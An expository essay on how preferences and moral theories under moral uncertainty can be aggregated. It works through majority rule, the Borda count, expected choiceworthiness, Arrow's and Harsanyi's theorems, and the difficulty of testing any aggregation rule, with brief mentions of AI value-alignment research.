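# Choosing how to aggregate preferences and moral theories when the choice cannot be independently tested

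## What an aggregation rule takes in, and what it would mean to test it

Preference aggregation is the problem of turning what several people want into one decision or ranking. Hiring committees, electorates choosing a president and governments setting a tax all face it. Social choice theory studies the possible methods. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda pioneered the field in the eighteenth century, and Kenneth Arrow, Amartya Sen and Duncan Black brought it to prominence in the twentieth.

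A single person can face a problem with nearly the same structure. Alice has £20, which she can spend on a meal at a pleasant restaurant or on four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. Even if she knows all the facts about bed nets, she may not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) call this moral uncertainty and ask how Alice ought to act under it. Instead of voters, she has several moral theories, each of which ranks her options and each of which she finds believable to some degree.

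MacAskill and colleagues treat aggregating moral theories as formally like aggregating preferences, with theories in place of individuals, but they note two differences. First, a theory should count in proportion to how much the decision-maker believes it, so the closer comparison is with a weighted vote. Second, social choice theorists generally assume that everyone supplies the same kind of information, while a morally uncertain person may have one theory that only ranks the options and another that assigns them quantities.

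Either way, somebody has to pick a rule for combining the inputs, and sensible rules give different results. It is much less obvious how anyone could tell if they had picked the wrong one.

### Rankings, strengths and credences

An evaluator is a person or moral theory that supplies a ranking or valuation. Ann, voting on whether the office buys tea or coffee, is an evaluator, and so is utilitarianism when Alice applies it to the bed nets. A profile consists of one ranking or valuation from each evaluator. If Ann puts tea first and Bo puts coffee first, those two rankings are the profile. An aggregation rule is a function that takes a profile, along with any weights or credences, and returns one overall ranking or choice. "Do whatever Ann wants" is an aggregation rule that social choice theorists call a dictatorship.

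On the standard definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, an aggregation rule is a function that maps inputs to outputs, like a table with one row for every possible profile. Five people who each vote for one of two options can produce 32 profiles. If every profile can lead to a win for either option or to a tie, there are 3 to the power of 32 ways of filling in the table, or about 1.85 quadrillion rules. Most of them are silly, such as the rule that elects whichever option the majority rejects. Even so, choosing a single rule takes some further requirement, which does not come from the votes. A commitment is a choice of this sort, which affects the result but is not settled by the inputs.

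Evaluators also differ in how much information they supply. An ordinal scale gives only the order of the options. MacAskill and colleagues suggest Kant's ethics as a plausible example. In this theory, murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but it makes little sense to ask which of those two gaps is larger. Any numbers in the right order represent such a theory equally well.

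An interval scale also gives ratios of differences, but its zero and unit are arbitrary. In Celsius, for example, the step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A moral theory can get an interval scale from how it treats risk. If a form of utilitarianism counts saving one person for certain as exactly as good as an even chance of saving two people or nobody, then the step from saving nobody to saving one person is as large as the step from saving one to saving two. If a function CW represents a theory on an interval scale, so does k × CW + c, for any positive k and any c. Because k is arbitrary, anyone who adds one theory's values to another's has to choose an exchange rate between them.

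A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 to 1, that a moral theory is true. Choiceworthiness is how strongly a theory favours an option, if the theory gives strengths and not just an order. *Making decisions under moral uncertainty*, an online introduction, illustrates both with Devon's choice between a fish curry and a tofu curry. Devon has credence 0.25 in a theory that the suffering of fish matters and 0.75 in a theory that it does not. He would enjoy the fish curry about twice as much as the tofu curry. The fish curry has a choiceworthiness of −90 if fish matter and 10 if they do not, and the tofu curry has 5 in both cases.

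Maximising expected choiceworthiness, or MEC, means choosing the option with the highest credence-weighted sum of choiceworthiness. For the fish curry the sum is 0.25 × −90 + 0.75 × 10 = −15, and for the tofu curry it is 5. Under MEC, Devon should therefore buy the tofu, even though he is 75% confident that the fish curry is the better choice, because buying the fish would do far more harm if the less likely theory were true. MacAskill and colleagues defend MEC as the default approach by arguing that moral uncertainty should be treated like uncertainty about facts, for which expected value is the standard tool. They restrict the claim to theories that have interval scales and a common unit. Devon's two theories share a unit because both put the same value on his enjoyment, but many pairs of theories have no common unit.

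### Five people, three options

Five people have to choose among options A, B and C. Three rank A over B over C, and the other two rank B over C over A.

Majority rule puts one option above another when more evaluators prefer it. Here A beats both B and C by three to two, so A wins. With three options, the Borda count gives an option 2 points for each first place, 1 for each second and 0 for each last, then adds them up. A gets 2 points from each of three people and none from the other two, for a total of 6. B gets 1 point from each of those three and 2 from each of the other two, for a total of 7. C gets 2 points in all, so B wins.

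Both rules have been applied correctly, but they use different information. Majority rule takes into account only that more people prefer A to B. The Borda count also takes into account that A comes last for two people while B never comes lower than second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* works through a larger election of this type, in which there are good arguments for each of two candidates, and traces the dispute over such cases back to Borda and Condorcet.

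The same disagreement can arise inside one head. Let a single decision-maker divide her belief between two theories, T1 and T2, with these valuations:

| Theory | Credence | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 0.6 | 20 | 7 | 0 |
| T2 | 0.4 | 0 | 20 | 18 |

T1 ranks the options as the three people do, and T2 ranks them as the two do. If the credences serve as votes, A beats B by 0.6 to 0.4. But B has the higher credence-weighted Borda score, 1.4 to A's 1.2. These are the earlier scores of 7 and 6 divided by five.

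Unlike the rankings, the table shows how far apart each theory places the options. On T2, B is only 2 better than C, while C is 18 better than A, so T2 treats B and C as nearly equal and A as far worse. A ballot that recorded only the order would lose this information. But the table does not establish that 20 in T1's row and 20 in T2's row are the same amount of anything.

### Three ways to be unverifiable

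In some settings, testing an aggregation rule is fairly ordinary empirical work. A jury, for example, votes on whether the defendant committed the crime, a question with a true answer. Condorcet proved that if each juror is more likely than not to be right, and the jurors err independently, then a majority is more reliable than any single juror, and its reliability approaches certainty as the jury grows. With five jurors who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 68% of the time. A researcher with a set of cases that later evidence had settled could count how often majority verdicts matched the truth, and do the same for a rival rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Franz Dietrich argues that nobody can obtain evidence for both of Condorcet's assumptions at once, but even then it is clear what would make a verdict wrong.

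With the five people and their three options it is harder to say what the answer key would contain. Someone who concludes that the rule "cannot be verified" could be making any of three claims:

- no fact exists for the rule to match
- a fact exists, but the outputs fit rival rules equally well
- any test of the rule must use that rule or another like it

People slide between these quite easily, and an argument for one of them is usually not an argument for the others.

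People who claim that there is no fact about which rule is correct need an argument about meaning or about the nature of value. Arrow held that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". The philosopher Edward Gracely, whom MacAskill and colleagues quote, called attempts to weigh the importance that rival moral theories attach to an act "ultimately meaningless and fruitless". But both remarks are about comparing strengths, which is narrower than the choice of a rule. Someone can consistently think that such comparisons are meaningless and that one rule is still correct. MacAskill and colleagues come close to this position, since they recommend the Borda count for theories that only rank options and share no scale.

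Philosophers such as Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman go further and doubt that there is any special "ought" for the morally uncertain. They think people should do what the true moral theory requires, whatever they believe. MacAskill and colleagues answer with the case of Susan, a doctor with one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a human called Anne and a chimpanzee called Charlotte. If Anne gets all of it, she survives at a welfare level of 50 and Charlotte dies. If Charlotte gets all of it, she survives at 100 and Anne dies. If Susan splits the drug, both survive at 49. Susan thinks it equally likely that chimpanzee welfare counts fully and that it counts for nothing. Splitting is slightly wrong either way, because it achieves 49 rather than 50 if chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing, and 98 rather than 100 if it counts fully. Yet splitting looks like the sensible choice, because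 giving the whole vial to either patient risks a grave wrong. If it is, there is a sense of "ought" in which Susan ought to split the drug, even though both theories imply that splitting is wrong.

The case is persuasive evidence against any rule that always picks an option some theory ranks first. But it does not show that a single correct rule exists, and it does not settle the choice between 7 to 6 and 3 to 2. The facts could exclude many rules without selecting one of the rest.

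The claim about rival rules is that a correct rule exists but the results do not show which one it is. Sometimes the rules agree. If one of the two dissenters in the example switches sides, so that four people rank A over B over C, A wins under majority rule and also wins the Borda count, 8 to 6. An observer who saw only elections like that could not tell which rule was in use, let alone which was correct. Cases where the rules give different answers are easy to construct, but they help only if somebody knows independently which answer was right.

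MacAskill and colleagues face a related difficulty with confidence in moral beliefs. Research on ordinary factual questions suggests that people who claim to be 98% certain are wrong about 30% of the time. They write that nobody can directly run that check on moral beliefs, because fundamental moral truths are necessarily true. The obstacle seems rather to be that ethics has no agreed way of looking up the answer. Whether the thousandth digit of π is a 7, a bet they discuss elsewhere in the book, is also a matter of necessity, yet anyone could score a guesser over a few hundred such digits. As an indirect check, they suggest that someone who is 99% confident in utilitarianism and converts to egalitarianism a year later was probably overconfident. Whether anything comparable works for an aggregation rule, and whether a rule's own outputs could ever show it to be wrong, are questions about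 evidence. A negative answer would not show that there was no fact of the matter, just as our inability to say exactly how many people were alive in 5000 BC does not show that there was no exact number.

The claim about tests is that they are circular. One way to grade a voting rule is to count the people it disappoints. In the contest between A and B, choosing A disappoints two people and choosing B disappoints three, so majority rule passes, but this test is itself majority rule. Grading the two options by their average place in the rankings puts B ahead, but that is the Borda count. Another test could add up how much each person stands to gain or lose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey have shown that total utility is greatest when each vote is weighted in proportion to the voter's stake. If the two people who prefer B have twice as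 much at stake as the others, B wins by 4 to 3. Using this test commits the examiner to a way of comparing stakes across people and a reason for adding them up.

Appeals to moral intuitions about particular cases can be similarly circular. A critic who thinks there is nothing wrong with eating meat might reject MEC because it sometimes implies that people should give it up. MacAskill and colleagues call this double-counting. The critic's doubts about vegetarianism have already lowered the critic's credence in the theories that forbid meat, so they should not count a second time against the rule that combines the theories.

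A circular test can still be useful. People check thermometers against other thermometers without concluding that temperature is unknowable. This is reassuring in large part because thermometers that work on different principles mostly agree, whereas majority rule and the Borda count can disagree even with only five people and three options. The claim that every test of an aggregation rule uses an aggregation rule is also universal, so a single test that used none would refute it.

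### Where an unchecked rule does most damage

None of this matters much for a group of friends choosing a restaurant. If the rule works badly for them, they complain and try something else the next week. They can correct it because the rule did not create their tastes and they are free to stop using it.

The choice of rule matters more when a decision-maker acts for many people over a long time. Suppose the five people in the example face a hundred decisions with the same pattern of preferences. Under majority rule, the same three people get their first choice every time and the other two get their last. Under the Borda count, those two get their first choice every time and the other three get their second. The Borda margin is only one point in each decision, but the choice of rule determines how all five people fare across the hundred.

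A decision-maker that also revises its own values loses part of the outside correction. Suppose the holder of T1 and T2 also uses her rule to decide which moral arguments to study and whose advice to seek. If the rule favours T1, she will tend to read T1's defenders, and her credence in T1 may well rise as a result. If she finds years later that the rule fits her values, that is weak evidence for the rule, because the rule helped produce those values. A charitable foundation with a permanent endowment faces this problem on a modest scale, and a state faces it on a larger one.

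*Accounting for Context* (2026) treats MEC as the standard way to aggregate under moral uncertainty and applies it to value alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act on human values. It considers the proposal that these systems should learn their users' values during use, as those values change, and objects that earlier versions of the proposal assumed people knew their values from the outset. It finds that when credences in moral theories shift with context, MEC can violate the Pareto condition, which requires the aggregate to prefer one option to another if every evaluator does. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) adds that the inputs go beyond moral theories, because an AI system also has to respect law and politeness. People are unsure how these different kinds of reasons combine, so a designer would have to choose how to weigh them before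 anyone had agreed on what the weighing should achieve.

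## Arrow's theorem and the choice among voting rules

We can test an aggregation rule without knowing the correct answers by listing the properties that any acceptable rule should have and checking whether it has them. In 1951, Kenneth Arrow published a proof that no rule can have all the properties on a short list, even though each seems modest. Economists call such properties axioms. Arrow called his "value judgments", which is a better name because people can reasonably reject them.

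### Arrow's conditions and the majority cycle

Arrow considered rules that take in everyone's ranking of a fixed set of options, with ties allowed, and return one overall ranking. In the version that is now standard, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out, there are five conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every possible profile. Three people can rank three options in 2,197 ways between them, since each person has 13 possible rankings once ties count.
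- Social ordering: the result is always complete and transitive. It compares every pair of options, and if it puts A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it puts A at least as high as C.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the aggregate.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the aggregate ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
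- No dictator: there is nobody whose strict preferences the aggregate follows in every profile.

Arrow's theorem is that no rule for two or more people satisfies all five conditions when there are at least three options. (The number of people must also be finite.)

Arrow's theorem holds only when there are at least three options, because majority rule meets all of its conditions when there are two. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only rule for two options that works for every profile, treats voters alike, treats the options alike and lets one extra vote break a tie.

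Condorcet discovered that majority rule can produce a cycle when there are three options. Suppose one person ranks A over B over C, another ranks B over C over A, and a third ranks C over A over B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one, so no option beats both of the others. If a committee with these preferences votes on one pair at a time, with the winner facing the remaining option, the order of the votes determines the outcome. If it starts with A against B, A wins and then loses to C. If it starts with B against C, the final winner is A, and if it starts with A against C, the final winner is B. Arrow later defended transitivity on the ground that a collective choice should not depend on the path taken to it.

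### From everyone to a dictator

The theorem shows that this is not limited to majority voting. Cato observes that most proofs have the same two steps. They track the power of groups under a rule that meets the other four conditions, and show that this power must end up with one person. A group is decisive for A over B if the aggregate ranks A above B whenever all the group's members do, whatever anyone else prefers.

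A group that is decisive for one pair of options is decisive for every pair. Suppose a group is decisive for A over B. Its members rank A over B over C, while everyone else ranks B above C and places A anywhere. The aggregate ranks A above B because the group is decisive, and B above C because everyone agrees, so by transitivity it ranks A above C. People outside the group may rank A and C either way, and independence means that nobody's ranking of B can affect the result for A and C. So the group is decisive for A over C too. Similar arguments cover every other pair.

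When a decisive group is split into two parts, one of the parts is also decisive. Suppose one part, the Reds, ranks A above both B and C, the other part, the Blues, ranks both A and C above B, and all other preferences are open. The aggregate ranks A above B because the whole decisive group does. If it also ranks A above C in every such profile, the Reds are decisive for A over C, since only they are certain to have that preference. Otherwise, the aggregate ranks C at least as high as A in some such profile, and therefore above B. Only the Blues are certain to prefer C to B, so they are decisive.

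The Pareto condition makes the whole population decisive. Some smaller group within it must therefore be decisive, and some smaller group within that, until the decisive group has one member, who is a dictator.

Piggins (2017), in *Sen's proofs of the Arrow and Gibbard theorems*, points out that the spreading step needs transitivity only for strict preferences, while the contraction step also needs it for ties. Letting ties be intransitive would therefore block the contraction step, but Allan Gibbard showed that it leads to an oligarchy, a group whose members can impose their unanimous preferences and can each veto a preference that goes against their own. In the running example, where three people rank A over B over C and two rank B over C over A, suppose all five are oligarchs. The aggregate ranks B above C, because all five do, and ties A with both. The rule eliminates C but doesn't settle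 the choice between A and B, on which the five disagree.

### What each rule gives up

If any one condition goes, some rule satisfies the other four:

| Rule | Condition it fails |
|---|---|
| Pairwise majority | Social ordering |
| Borda count | Independence |
| Do whatever Ann wants | No dictator |
| Return the same ranking whatever the votes | Weak Pareto |
| Pairwise majority, for cycle-free profiles only | Unrestricted domain |

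Few people would defend Ann's dictatorship or the constant ranking. The dispute is mostly between majority rule and the Borda count, and much of it is about independence.

In the running example, B wins the Borda count by 7 to 6. If C withdraws, the same ballots give A 3 points and B 2, so A wins. C's presence therefore determines whether A or B wins, even though all five people rank B above C.

Strictly, Arrow's condition compares two profiles with the same options, though he caused some confusion by illustrating it with a candidate who dies after the vote. The Borda count fails the strict version as well. If C stays in the contest and the two dissenters now rank B over A over C, A wins by 8 to 7, even though nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

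The Borda count also rewards lying in this example. If the two dissenters actually rank B over A over C, they can get B elected by ranking A below C. Under majority rule, this lie would not affect the contest between A and B. Borda reportedly replied to this complaint that his scheme was for honest people. Proofs of a later theorem by Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite connect vulnerability to strategic voting with violations of independence, which gives voters a practical reason to want independence.

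Arrow gave a different reason for independence, arguing that nobody can observe preferences about unavailable options. But this only partly supports independence, which also excludes preferences about available ones. The political scientist Gerry Mackie gives the example of the 2000 American presidential election. It seems right that the choice between George W. Bush and Al Gore should not depend on what voters thought of Abraham Lincoln, but it is less clear that it should ignore what they thought of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot.

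*Borda’s Rule and Arrow’s Independence Condition* (Maskin 2024) argues that independence is unjustifiably strict because it prevents a rule from reflecting how strongly voters feel. In the running example, two people who would rather have C than A plausibly dislike A more than two people who put A second, but independence prevents a rule from using that evidence. Maskin proposes a weaker condition that still stops minor candidates from spoiling an election by splitting another candidate's support.

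### Sen's diagnosis

In his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Sen (1999) attributes the impossibility to the limited information that Arrow's rules use. They take in people's rankings of the options, but nothing about how one person's gains compare with another's. Suppose someone proposes moving a little money from Peter, who is rich, to Paul, who is poor. Paul is in favour and Peter is against. If their fortunes were reversed, their rankings would be the same, even though taking from the poor is very different from taking from the rich. A rule could in principle use the options themselves to identify who is poor, but Sen points out that Arrow's conditions jointly exclude this too.

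Measuring the strength of each person's preferences is not enough by itself to avoid Arrow's theorem. Sen proved in 1970 that the theorem still holds if everyone has an interval scale but nobody can compare one person's units with another's, because two values on such a scale carry no more information than their order. If someone gives A 20 and B 7, changing the zero and the unit turns these into 1 and 0, or into 1,000 and 999. Judging whether the gap between A and B is large requires comparing it with another gap, such as the one between B and C, but independence excludes any information about C when ranking A and B.

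Arrow's impossibility result no longer holds if a rule can use interpersonal comparisons, and Sen shows that even ordinal comparisons are enough. If the comparisons show who is worse off than whom, a rule can rank options by how well off the worst-off person is. If units of utility are also comparable between people, a rule can add utilities, as John Harsanyi argued it should.

But the ballots contain no evidence about how one person's units compare with another's, and a small change in that comparison can change the winner. Suppose the three people who favour A have the values that T1 had earlier (20 for A and 7 for B), and the other two have those of T2 (0 for A and 20 for B). If one unit means the same for everyone, A totals 60 and B totals 61, so B wins. If the three people's units count for 3% more, A wins by 61.8 to 61.63.

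Not every case is this close. Sen remarks that Nero's gain from the burning of Rome was surely smaller than the combined losses of the other Romans, which is true at any sensible exchange rate. He has shown how to work with such partial comparisons, and thinks they are often enough for a decision. This is a good answer to people who reject all comparisons because they cannot make precise ones, but it does not help with a case like 60 against 61.

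Someone must also decide what to compare. Sen is wary of using pleasure or desire, because people who have long been poor or oppressed may learn to want little, and a measure of satisfaction would then understate how badly off they are. Alternatives include income and what Sen calls capability, a person's real opportunity to live well. These measures can rank the same two people differently. If the comparisons are only opinions, people will disagree and someone will have to combine their views, which Sen notes "looks like a social choice exercise on its own". This is less of a problem if it is a fact that some people are more miserable than others.

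Grading can avoid Arrow's impossibility, but only if voters mean roughly the same thing by grades such as "good". Suppose each voter grades every option from "excellent" to "terrible", and the rule ranks options by their median grade. With an odd number of voters, this rule meets all of Arrow's conditions, restated for grades. Arrow acknowledged late in life that his framework had left grading out. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if voters' standards might differ widely, grades carry no more information than rankings, and a closely related impossibility result applies.

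### Moral theories in place of voters

If credences serve as vote shares, a single person can face a majority cycle. This happens if she divides her credence equally among three theories that rank A, B and C as the three voters did. Whether Arrow's theorem should worry her depends on whether his conditions are as reasonable for theories as for people.

Transitivity is, if anything, more reasonable to require of someone weighing moral theories than of a group. The economist James Buchanan objected that Arrow had applied a standard of individual rationality to a group. That objection does not apply to her, because she is an individual.

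The Pareto condition also looks plausible, since it would be odd to rank B over A if every theory a person finds believable ranks A over B. But satisfying it in each choice separately may not be enough. Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that the Borda count and other methods that avoid comparing stakes can recommend a series of choices that every theory the person holds ranks below the opposite series.

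The case for banning dictators is weaker for moral theories than for citizens. In the running example, T1 has a credence of 0.6, so it wins every contest under pairwise majority and is a dictator in Arrow's sense. Giving one citizen that power would be outrageous, but following a theory one is nearly certain of is not obviously a mistake. The objection to doing so comes from cases like Susan's, where little is at stake according to the favoured theory but a lot according to another. Rankings do not show how much is at stake under each theory.

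The philosopher Susan Hurley rejected unrestricted domain for moral criteria. A voter might have preferred B to A, but a moral criterion can rank given options only one way, so a rule for combining criteria need not handle every imaginable profile. This is a good argument against applying the theorem in its usual form. However, some versions of the theorem use a single profile and replace independence with the requirement that two pairs of options with the same pattern of support get the same verdict. Paul Samuelson ridiculed this requirement when applied to people's preferences, because it ignores facts such as who is poor. His complaint has less force for theories, because if poverty matters according to a theory, its ranking of the options already reflects that.

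Two of the arguments for independence no longer apply when moral theories take the place of voters. Moral theories do not vote strategically, and anyone can work out what utilitarianism implies about an option that is not available. The remaining worry is that trivial changes to the list of options will alter the result, which MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge as an objection to the Borda count they recommend. With credences of 0.6 and 0.4, B beats A by 1.4 to 1.2 under the Borda count. Suppose A is a donation that the decision-maker could make by card or by bank transfer, and both theories rank the card slightly higher. If she lists these as separate options, paying by card scores 2.2 and B scores only 1.8. Listing both methods changes what she should do, even though how she pays has no real moral importance. She could merge the two or give each less weight, but then she needs a view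 about which differences between options matter.

### What failing an axiom proves

Axioms can be used to test voting rules. Two preference profiles can show that the Borda count violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, even if nobody knows whether A or B was the right choice in either profile. But every rule in Arrow's framework violates at least one axiom, so a violation is decisive against a rule only if that axiom matters more than the ones its rivals violate.

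MacAskill's case for the Borda count depends on that ranking of axioms. In *Will MacAskill on normative uncertainty*, he says he prefers it mainly because it satisfies what he calls Updating Consistency, which requires that if someone becomes more confident in a theory, the overall ranking does not get worse by that theory's standards. He says very few voting systems have this property. Someone who thinks it more important that the method of payment should not affect a moral decision could agree about which axioms each rule satisfies and still reach the opposite conclusion.

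Sometimes failing an axiom is not a defect. A jury that convicts only with a two-thirds majority violates the condition in May's theorem that a voting rule treat both options alike. People accept this because they think convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one.

A proof that only one rule satisfies a list of axioms helps us understand what the rule does, but it supports the rule only as far as there are good reasons for choosing that particular list. Sen observes that such a proof is always close to an impossibility result. A theorist adds axioms until only one rule satisfies them all, and has to stop before adding one that this rule violates too.

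A good reply to all this is that some axioms have far better support than others. Arrow thought the Pareto condition "not debatable except perhaps on a philosophy of systematically denying people whatever they want". That goes a little too far, since Sen has shown that the Pareto condition can conflict with giving each person the final say over some private matter. Still, people who agree about little else reject the constant ranking and Ann's dictatorship without needing a precise ordering of the axioms. They can reject a rule that elects whichever option the majority rejects in the same way, because it produces cycles just as majority rule does and also violates Pareto. This last comparison assumes that one rule cannot be better than another if it is worse on some axioms and better on none. That is the Pareto condition applied to axioms instead of people, but few people would object to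 it.

The axioms can also be satisfied together if some profiles never arise. Suppose three bears must agree on the temperature of their porridge. Papa likes it as hot as possible and Mama as cold as possible, while Baby likes it warm and would rather have it hot than cold. Each bear has a favourite point on a common scale and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. Duncan Black called such preferences single-peaked, and proved in 1948 that majority rule always produces a ranking when voters have them and are odd in number. The median voter's favourite wins, which here is Baby's warm porridge.

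The running example is also single-peaked, with the options in the order A, B, C, and majority rule ranks A over B over C. If every possible profile were single-peaked in this order, majority rule would satisfy all of Arrow's other conditions. The Borda count would still violate independence, because the profile in which A wins by 8 to 7 is single-peaked too. So on this domain majority rule does better on Arrow's conditions, however one ranks them. A supporter of the Borda count has to argue, as Maskin does, that independence should not be one of the conditions at all.

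How often preferences have this shape is an empirical question. Christian List and colleagues found in experiments with deliberative polls, in which citizens discuss an issue before giving their views, that discussion sometimes brings preferences closer to it. Preferences are much less likely to have this shape in disputes over shares. For example, when three people divide six slices of cake and each wants as much as possible, two of them prefer a 4-0-2 split to 3-3-0, two prefer 0-2-4 to 4-0-2, and two prefer 3-3-0 to 0-2-4. Tax and welfare policy often involves dividing money in a similar way, so majority cycles are a practical problem there.

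## Harsanyi's theorem and the weights that choices do not reveal

Arrow's rules use only people's rankings of options. Four years after Arrow published his theorem, Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, started from people's rankings of risky prospects, which carry more information. He concluded that, under a few apparently modest conditions, society must rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, consider this a strong candidate for the most important contribution to ethical theory of the last century. But the theorem does not determine the size of the weights, and nobody can infer them from the resulting choices alone.

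A lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome, such as an even chance of A or C. According to expected utility theory, a rational person can attach a number to each outcome so that she prefers one lottery to another exactly when the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' numbers is higher. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that such numbers exist for anyone whose preferences satisfy four axioms. Her ranking of lotteries must be complete and transitive. Mixing the same chance of a third lottery into two others must not reverse her preference between them. And if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, she must prefer some mixture of X and Z to Y, and Y to some other mixture of X and Z. Economists call these numbers VNM utilities, and they form an interval scale.

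Harsanyi's theorem has three conditions:

- Each individual's ranking of lotteries satisfies the expected-utility axioms.
- Society's ranking, which may simply be one person's view of what is good for society, satisfies them too.
- The Pareto condition holds for lotteries. If two lotteries are equally good for everyone, they are equally good for society, and if one is at least as good for everyone and better for somebody, it is better for society.

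In the version that Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) give in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, the conclusion is that for every choice of VNM utilities u1 to un for the individuals and W for society, there are positive weights a1 to an and a constant b such that

W = a1u1 + a2u2 + ... + anun + b.

Harsanyi's theorem is consistent with Arrow's because it concerns a single profile of preferences. Arrow's independence condition restricts how a rule behaves when people's rankings change, but Harsanyi's conditions allow the weights to change whenever anyone's preferences do.

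### Why the utilities add up

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain the result with fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least, so let each person's utility be 1 for a banana and 0 for a coconut. Let social utility be 1 if both get bananas and 0 if both get coconuts. Suppose Ann finds an apple as good as a 60% chance of a banana and a 40% chance of a coconut, which makes her utility for an apple 0.6. By the same test, Bob's utility for a strawberry is 0.5. The problem is to find the social utility of giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry.

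A coin toss could decide who gets what in two ways. In the first, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob the strawberry, while tails gives them both coconuts. In the second, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob a coconut, while tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob the strawberry. Either way, Ann has an even chance of an apple and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry, so the two lotteries are equally good for each of them and, by the Pareto condition, equally good for society. The first has half the social utility of giving Ann the apple and Bob the strawberry. The second has half the social utility of giving only Ann her apple, plus half that of giving only Bob his strawberry. So the social utility of giving both is the sum of the social utilities of giving each alone.

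If Bob gets a coconut whatever happens, the Pareto condition makes society's ranking follow Ann's. Let w be the social utility of giving a banana to Ann alone. Then giving an apple to her alone has a social utility of 0.6w, because she finds it as good as a 60% chance of the banana. If v is the corresponding number for Bob's banana, his strawberry is worth 0.5v. Giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry therefore has a social utility of 0.6w + 0.5v, which is a weighted sum of their utilities. The weights w and v add up to 1, because giving both people bananas has a social utility of 1. The argument's only other requirement is that both weights are positive, so they could be 0.5 and 0.5, or 0.99 and 0.01.

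A critic can reject the step that uses the coin toss. In the first lottery, the two people do well or badly together, while in the second, one always gets a coconut and the other gets something better. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, points out that people who value equality for its own sake therefore have a principled reason to reject the Pareto condition for lotteries. Peter Diamond objected instead to the second condition. If a single dose of medicine can save either of two patients, it may be equally good to save either one and yet better to toss a coin, because that is fairer. Expected utility theory does not allow society to prefer the coin toss in this case.

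Both objections are serious when the evaluators are people. They have less force for moral theories, because a theory such as Kant's ethics is not wronged if it loses every decision. The result also does not require the Pareto condition to hold exactly. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that small violations of the condition produce a rule still close to a weighted sum.

### Weights without units

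Suppose that W = a1u1 + a2u2. Multiply the first person's utilities by some positive number k and divide her weight by k:

(a1/k) × (k × u1) + a2u2 = a1u1 + a2u2.

The two changes cancel for every outcome, so they also cancel in the average for every lottery, and society makes the same choices as before. The first person's choices do not reveal the scale either, because k × u1 represents her preferences just as well as u1 does. Anyone who observes society's choices can learn at most the product of a weight and a scale.

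"Equal weights" therefore has no meaning until somebody has chosen the units. As *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) notes, one can always absorb the weights into the utility functions and write Harsanyi's result as an unweighted sum. A planner who gives Ann a weight of 0.99 and Bob a weight of 0.01 can truthfully claim to count every unit equally if she measures Ann's banana as 99 units and Bob's as 1.

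Harsanyi knew that his conditions did not settle this. He wrote in a note that value judgements might influence the weights, and that further postulates could prevent this only to the extent that comparisons of utility had an objective basis. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) derives equal weights, but only by adding a condition on when the planner is indifferent. Greaves cites other theorems that add an anonymity axiom, under which it makes no difference who has which utility. The axiom is attractive, but swapping Ann's utility with Bob's makes sense only if a given number means the same on both their scales. The 0-to-1 scales in the fruit example would make the swap possible, but only by assuming that getting a banana instead of a coconut matters equally to both.

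People who apply the theorem have to supply the weights themselves. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues cite it in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) to justify taking a weighted sum of people's preferences about an AI system's behaviour, and treat the weights as an input.

Even with fixed units, choices may not determine the weights if the evaluators are too similar. Fleurbaey and Mongin state that the weights are unique only if the utilities are affinely independent, which means that no person's utility is a weighted sum of the others' plus a constant. In the running example, society's choices reveal the combined weight of the three people who share T1's valuations, but not how it is divided among them. The choices would be the same if one of the three had all of that weight and the other two had none.

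Fleurbaey and Mongin also construct a case in which weights can be negative. Suppose a third person's utility, u3, and society's utility both always equal 2u1 + 2u2. Society's utility then also equals 4u1 + 4u2 − u3, so we could describe the same ranking as counting the third person's interests against him, even though society always chooses what he prefers.

### Credences and exchange rates

The same gap exists for someone who divides her belief between T1 and T2. Under MEC, T1's weight is her credence in it multiplied by k, where k is the number of T2's units that she treats as equal to one of T1's. On T1, A is 13 better than B, and on T2, B is 20 better than A. With credences of 0.6 in T1 and 0.4 in T2, A therefore beats B exactly when 0.6 × 13 × k > 0.4 × 20, which requires k to be above about 1.026. A similar calculation for A and C gives a threshold of 0.6 for k.

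| Exchange rate k | Overall ranking |
|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | B over C over A |
| Between 0.6 and about 1.026 | B over A over C |
| Above about 1.026 | A over B over C |

Both theories rank B above C, so the Pareto condition excludes the three strict rankings that put C above B. The table contains the other three. Harsanyi's theorem places no further restriction on the order of A, B and C.

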